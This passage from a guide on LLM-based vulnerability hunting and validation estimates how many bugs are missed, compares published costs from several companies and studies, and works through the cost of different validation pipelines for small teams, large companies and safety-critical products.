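This estimate is too low if the hunters tend to miss the same bugs. The same counts would also fit a total of 150 if the hunters' successes had a correlation of about 0.29. In Song's experiment with 150 planted errors, Claude found 56 and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 in common. The formula gives about 102, nearly a third below the true total, even though the reviewers came from different model families.

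The problem also occurs with real vulnerabilities. *QuiLL* (2025), which tested older models including GPT-4 and Llama 3, found some published vulnerabilities that nearly all of them explained correctly and several that none could explain. If neither hunter can recognise a bug, it appears in neither list, and the formula can't account for it.

Other mistakes make the estimate too high. If the team fails to match 5 of the 30 shared bugs across the two lists, the overlap falls to 25 and the estimate rises to 120. False positives also inflate it, since they lengthen the lists and often appear in only one. When the company Contrast Security compared three scanning tools, only 5% of the findings appeared in all three tools' results. Without checking the findings, nobody can tell how much of the difference comes from missed bugs and how much from false alarms.

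The method also assumes that both hunters examined the same code. HackerOne found that a run covering only part of a codebase can produce results that look as complete as a full run's. Its harness now fails any run that hasn't reviewed enough code.

If the bugs are confirmed and deduplicated and coverage is full, the team can treat the result as a rough minimum. It will be more useful if the two bug finders work very differently, for example if one is a language model and the other a conventional tool such as AFL++.

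### What teams actually pay

Cloudflare spends almost all its computing budget on hunting for bugs. Each pass after the first costs about half as much, so four passes cost about 2.5 times as much as one. Cloudflare doesn't publish dollar amounts. It limits the number of tasks for each repository so that it can spend more where hunters are finding bugs.

In HoF-Bench, most of the cost came from triage instead, probably because the hunters already had the right files and each finding went through several reviews. A team therefore needs to measure its own spending before deciding which stage to make cheaper.

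Elastic gives the clearest prices for checking an existing report. Claude's analysis, including a separate adversarial review, costs $0.50 to $1.15 per report. An attempt to reproduce the bug costs another $0.80 to $4.90 and confirms it about half the time. A typical report costs about $2 in total, whereas a senior engineer would spend 30 to 60 minutes on it. Elastic's agents start from steps written by an outside researcher, so a validator that must write its own test may cost more.

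Lu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do the Tokens Go?*, measured the cost of finding and triggering a bug without a description of it. They gave four agents the same ten tasks in C and C++ projects, along with the program's entry point. Using DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the agent OpenCode triggered a crash in all ten tasks for $8.58, or $0.86 per success. Another agent, Cybench, used the same model and succeeded in five for $49.34, or $9.87 per success. Each agent tried each task only once.

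Some of those crashes may have come from bugs other than the intended one. If a success also requires that the input cause no failure on the patched version, OpenCode has eight successes at $1.07 each and Cybench has three at $16.45 each. Across all the runs, which also tested ways to cut costs, about 60% of the tokens went on understanding the code and working out how to trigger a bug. A validator that receives the exact location and a specific claim could probably avoid some of that work.

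Costs can be much lower for small programs and simple bugs. *Taint-Style Vulnerability Detection and Confirmation for Node.js Packages Using LLM Agent Reasoning* (2026) reports an average of $0.084 in model fees for each package its system exploited. The system looks for outside input that reaches a dangerous operation in a JavaScript package.

A tool's published cost may not hold for another codebase. RepoAudit, a model-based audit tool, averaged $2.54 and 0.44 hours per project in figures cited by *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026). In *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026), it averaged $172.77, 68 times as much, and took more than 13 hours on one project. That study found that costs were highly sensitive to prompts and workflow.

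#### The price of a validated finding

Pesoli and colleagues recommend dividing the cost of both finding and validating bugs by the number of real vulnerabilities:

cost per validated finding = (search cost + validation cost) / (number of candidates × share that are real)

Teams often lack public figures for all of these. Anthropic spent less than $20,000 on a thousand runs against the operating system OpenBSD and reported several dozen findings. If that means 24 to 48 findings, the average cost before human validation was at most $833 per finding for 24, or $417 for 48. The run that found the best-known bug cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

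Pesoli and colleagues illustrate the cost of human validation with an example based on Anthropic's work with Firefox, in which 112 reports led to 22 accepted vulnerabilities. They assume 0.5 to 2 hours per report at $100 to $250 an hour, so validation would cost $5,600 to $56,000 in total, or $255 to $2,545 per accepted vulnerability. Contrast Security assumes 30 minutes at about $72 an hour, or $36 per finding, which is less than the $50 minimum per report in the Firefox example. Neither estimate comes from timed reviews, though Elastic's 30 to 60 minutes per report suggests that the shorter times are realistic for routine cases.

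Agarwal's campaign shows how much the total cost depends on labour. Subscription fees were about $250, or roughly $62 for each of the four CVE entries, but this excludes a month of Agarwal's own work. Even one hour of work a day, at $100 an hour, would have added $3,100.

### Pricing the 1,000-candidate example

Suppose a model check costs $2, a test $10 and a human review $150. The 1,000 candidates include 300 real vulnerabilities, and the first validator passes 410, of which 270 are real. For simplicity, assume people make no mistakes, tests confirm 60% of the real candidates and none of the false ones, and a person reviews every confirmed candidate. The totals below exclude hunting and the first model check, which cost the same in every case.

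| What happens after the first validator | Real bugs kept | Human reviews | Total cost | Cost per real bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People review all 410 survivors | 270 | 410 | $61,500 | $228 |
| A same-family validator (*r* = 0.6) must also accept | 259 | 354 | $54,000 | $208 |
| A cross-family validator (*r* = 0.2) must also accept | 248 | 299 | $45,600 | $184 |
| Cross-family validator, with tests for the 111 survivors it rejects | 261 | 312 | $48,700 | $186 |
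| The same, plus tests for the 111 first-validator rejects it accepts | 274 | 325 | $52,900 | $193 |
| People review everything that either model accepts | 292 | 521 | $80,200 | $275 |
| People review only survivors that a test confirms | 162 | 162 | $28,400 | $175 |

Having people review only what a test confirms costs the least per real bug, at $175, but it also loses the most bugs, 138 of the 300.

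Comparing the cost of each additional bug is more useful. A strict cross-family check costs $45,600 and keeps 248 bugs. Testing the 111 disputed survivors keeps about 13 more, at roughly $236 each. Even if tests confirmed only 20% of the real bugs among them, each additional bug would cost about $407. Sending the first validator's rejects to the second model and testing the ones it accepts adds another 13 bugs, at about $327 each.

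With both sets of tests, the team keeps 274 bugs for $52,900. That is more bugs for less money than having people review all 410 survivors or adding a strict same-family check. Having people review everything that either model accepts keeps another 17 bugs at about $1,577 each, which makes sense only if missing a bug would cost the team more than that.

Compared with having people review all 410 survivors, the strict cross-family check saves about $734 for each real bug it loses. At Contrast Security's $36 per review, it would save only about $147 per lost bug. A team that pays less for human review therefore has less reason to let a model reject candidates permanently.

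A more expensive hunt also makes false rejections more costly. If the hunt cost $20,000, keeping only test-confirmed bugs would cost $299 per bug instead of $175. The cross-family check with tests for the disputed survivors would cost $263 per bug.

The example assumes that the second family is as capable as the first and that the test environments already exist. If the team has to build a new environment for each disputed candidate, testing will cost far more than $10.

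### The checks compared

The prices with a company's name come from published figures. The other entries are estimates based on how each check works.

| Check | Errors it removes | Errors it leaves | Coverage | Cost per candidate | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary code that checks files, paths and formats | Invented files and malformed patches | Any plausible mistake | Every candidate | Almost nothing | Seconds |
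| Same-family validator in a fresh context | Slips from the hunter's session | Assumptions the family shares | Most classes of bug, within the files it can read | $0.50–$1.15 at Elastic | Up to 30 minutes at Elastic |
| Cross-family validator | Some of the hunter family's assumptions | Cases that are hard for every model | The same, except where the model refuses | Similar, plus a second supplier | Minutes |
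| Running a test | Claims that the program's behaviour contradicts | Wrong attacker models and faulty oracles | Good for memory errors, poor for permissions and rare timing | $0.80–$4.90 at Elastic, plus any new environment | Up to 30 minutes at Elastic, or days if equipment is missing |
| In-house review | Misjudged intent, deployment and severity | Mistakes that a persuasive report passes on | Any class, but few cases | 30–60 minutes of an engineer's time at Elastic | Hours or days |
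| Outside review | Some of the organisation's own blind spots | Misunderstandings about deployment | Usually a selected set | Negotiated fee | Days, or months if there is a queue |
| Random audit of rejects | False rejections in the sample | Bugs that no hunter raised | An estimate for all rejects | Same as a human review | Weekly or monthly |

Delays can also waste effort. According to Anthropic's dashboard, human triage is the slowest part of its disclosure process. Garrity found 18 vulnerabilities in Anthropic's ledger that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, so some of the work of validating and reporting them brought no benefit.

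Automated checks can also take hours. Cloudflare needs around 14 hours to get from the first hunt to proposed patches for a typical repository of about 30,000 lines, and its slowest scan has taken that long by itself. Cloudflare therefore scans whole repositories periodically and recommends smaller, cheaper harnesses for checking individual code changes. Urgent fixes take about five days to reach production after a person reviews them, and the rest take 15 to 20 days.

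### Which checks to run first

Suppose a candidate must pass two checks, A and B. Check A costs *c*_A and accepts a share *a*_A of candidates, and B has the corresponding values. Running A first costs *c*_A + *a*_A*c*_B per candidate, because only the candidates that pass A reach B. Comparing this with the reverse order shows that A should go first if

*c*_A / (1 − *a*_A) < *c*_B / (1 − *a*_B)

Each side of the formula is the cost of rejecting one candidate. In the example, that cost is about $3.40 for the first model check, $7.40 for a second from another family and $439 for a human review, so the model checks should come before the human review. The formula assumes that each check accepts the same share of candidates in either order, which is only approximately true when their errors correlate.

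The formula also counts every rejection as useful, even when the candidate is a real bug. If a failed test counted as a rejection, tests would remove candidates for about $16.50 each, but 108 of the 248 they removed from the first validator's survivors would be real bugs. Tests should therefore be used to confirm candidates early, but not to reject them on their own.

#### A small team

For a first harness, Cloudflare recommends only reconnaissance, hunting and separate validation, with a database to store results. It suggests adding an agent to handle duplicates only when they become a serious problem.

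After ordinary code has checked the files and formats, a validator from the same model family should try to refute each candidate in a fresh context. The harness then runs the proof of concept on a clean copy of the program. A person reviews the confirmed candidates first, then the most serious ones that the team couldn't test. For claims about permissions, the person should record a verdict before reading the model's argument.

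A team with few candidates can delay adding a second model family. With 50 candidates in the same proportions as the example, about 20 would pass the first validator. A cross-family check would then save five or six human reviews, worth around $800, which may not cover the cost of setting up and maintaining a second supplier. The team should still review a few randomly chosen rejects each month and pool the results until the sample is large enough to be useful.

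#### A large company

A company with thousands of candidates can justify sending all of them to both model families, including those the first rejects. Candidates that both accept go to testing and then to a person who knows the deployment. If the models disagree, the harness runs a test, and a person examines serious cases that the test can't settle. In the example, testing the disputed candidates keeps 274 real bugs at $193 each, not counting the cost of reviewing any unconfirmed candidates.

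The company should pay for reusable test environments before it adds a third or fourth model, because the environments help with cases that several models may all misjudge. It should also measure *r* again whenever either supplier changes its model, and audit rejected findings separately for each major class of bug. Outside reviewers are most useful for critical findings and for a random sample that the company's own security team didn't choose.

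#### A safety-critical product

Missing a vulnerability in the software of a medical device or an aircraft can cost far more than the $1,577 per extra bug in the example, so a person should review every candidate that either model accepts. The team should also test on the real hardware where possible, because a simulator may lack the setting or timing that makes the bug appear.

A separate organisation with its own budget should review the serious findings and choose random samples of accepted and rejected candidates. If both models reject a serious candidate, the rejection should become final only after a person records which line of code or setting makes the attack impossible.
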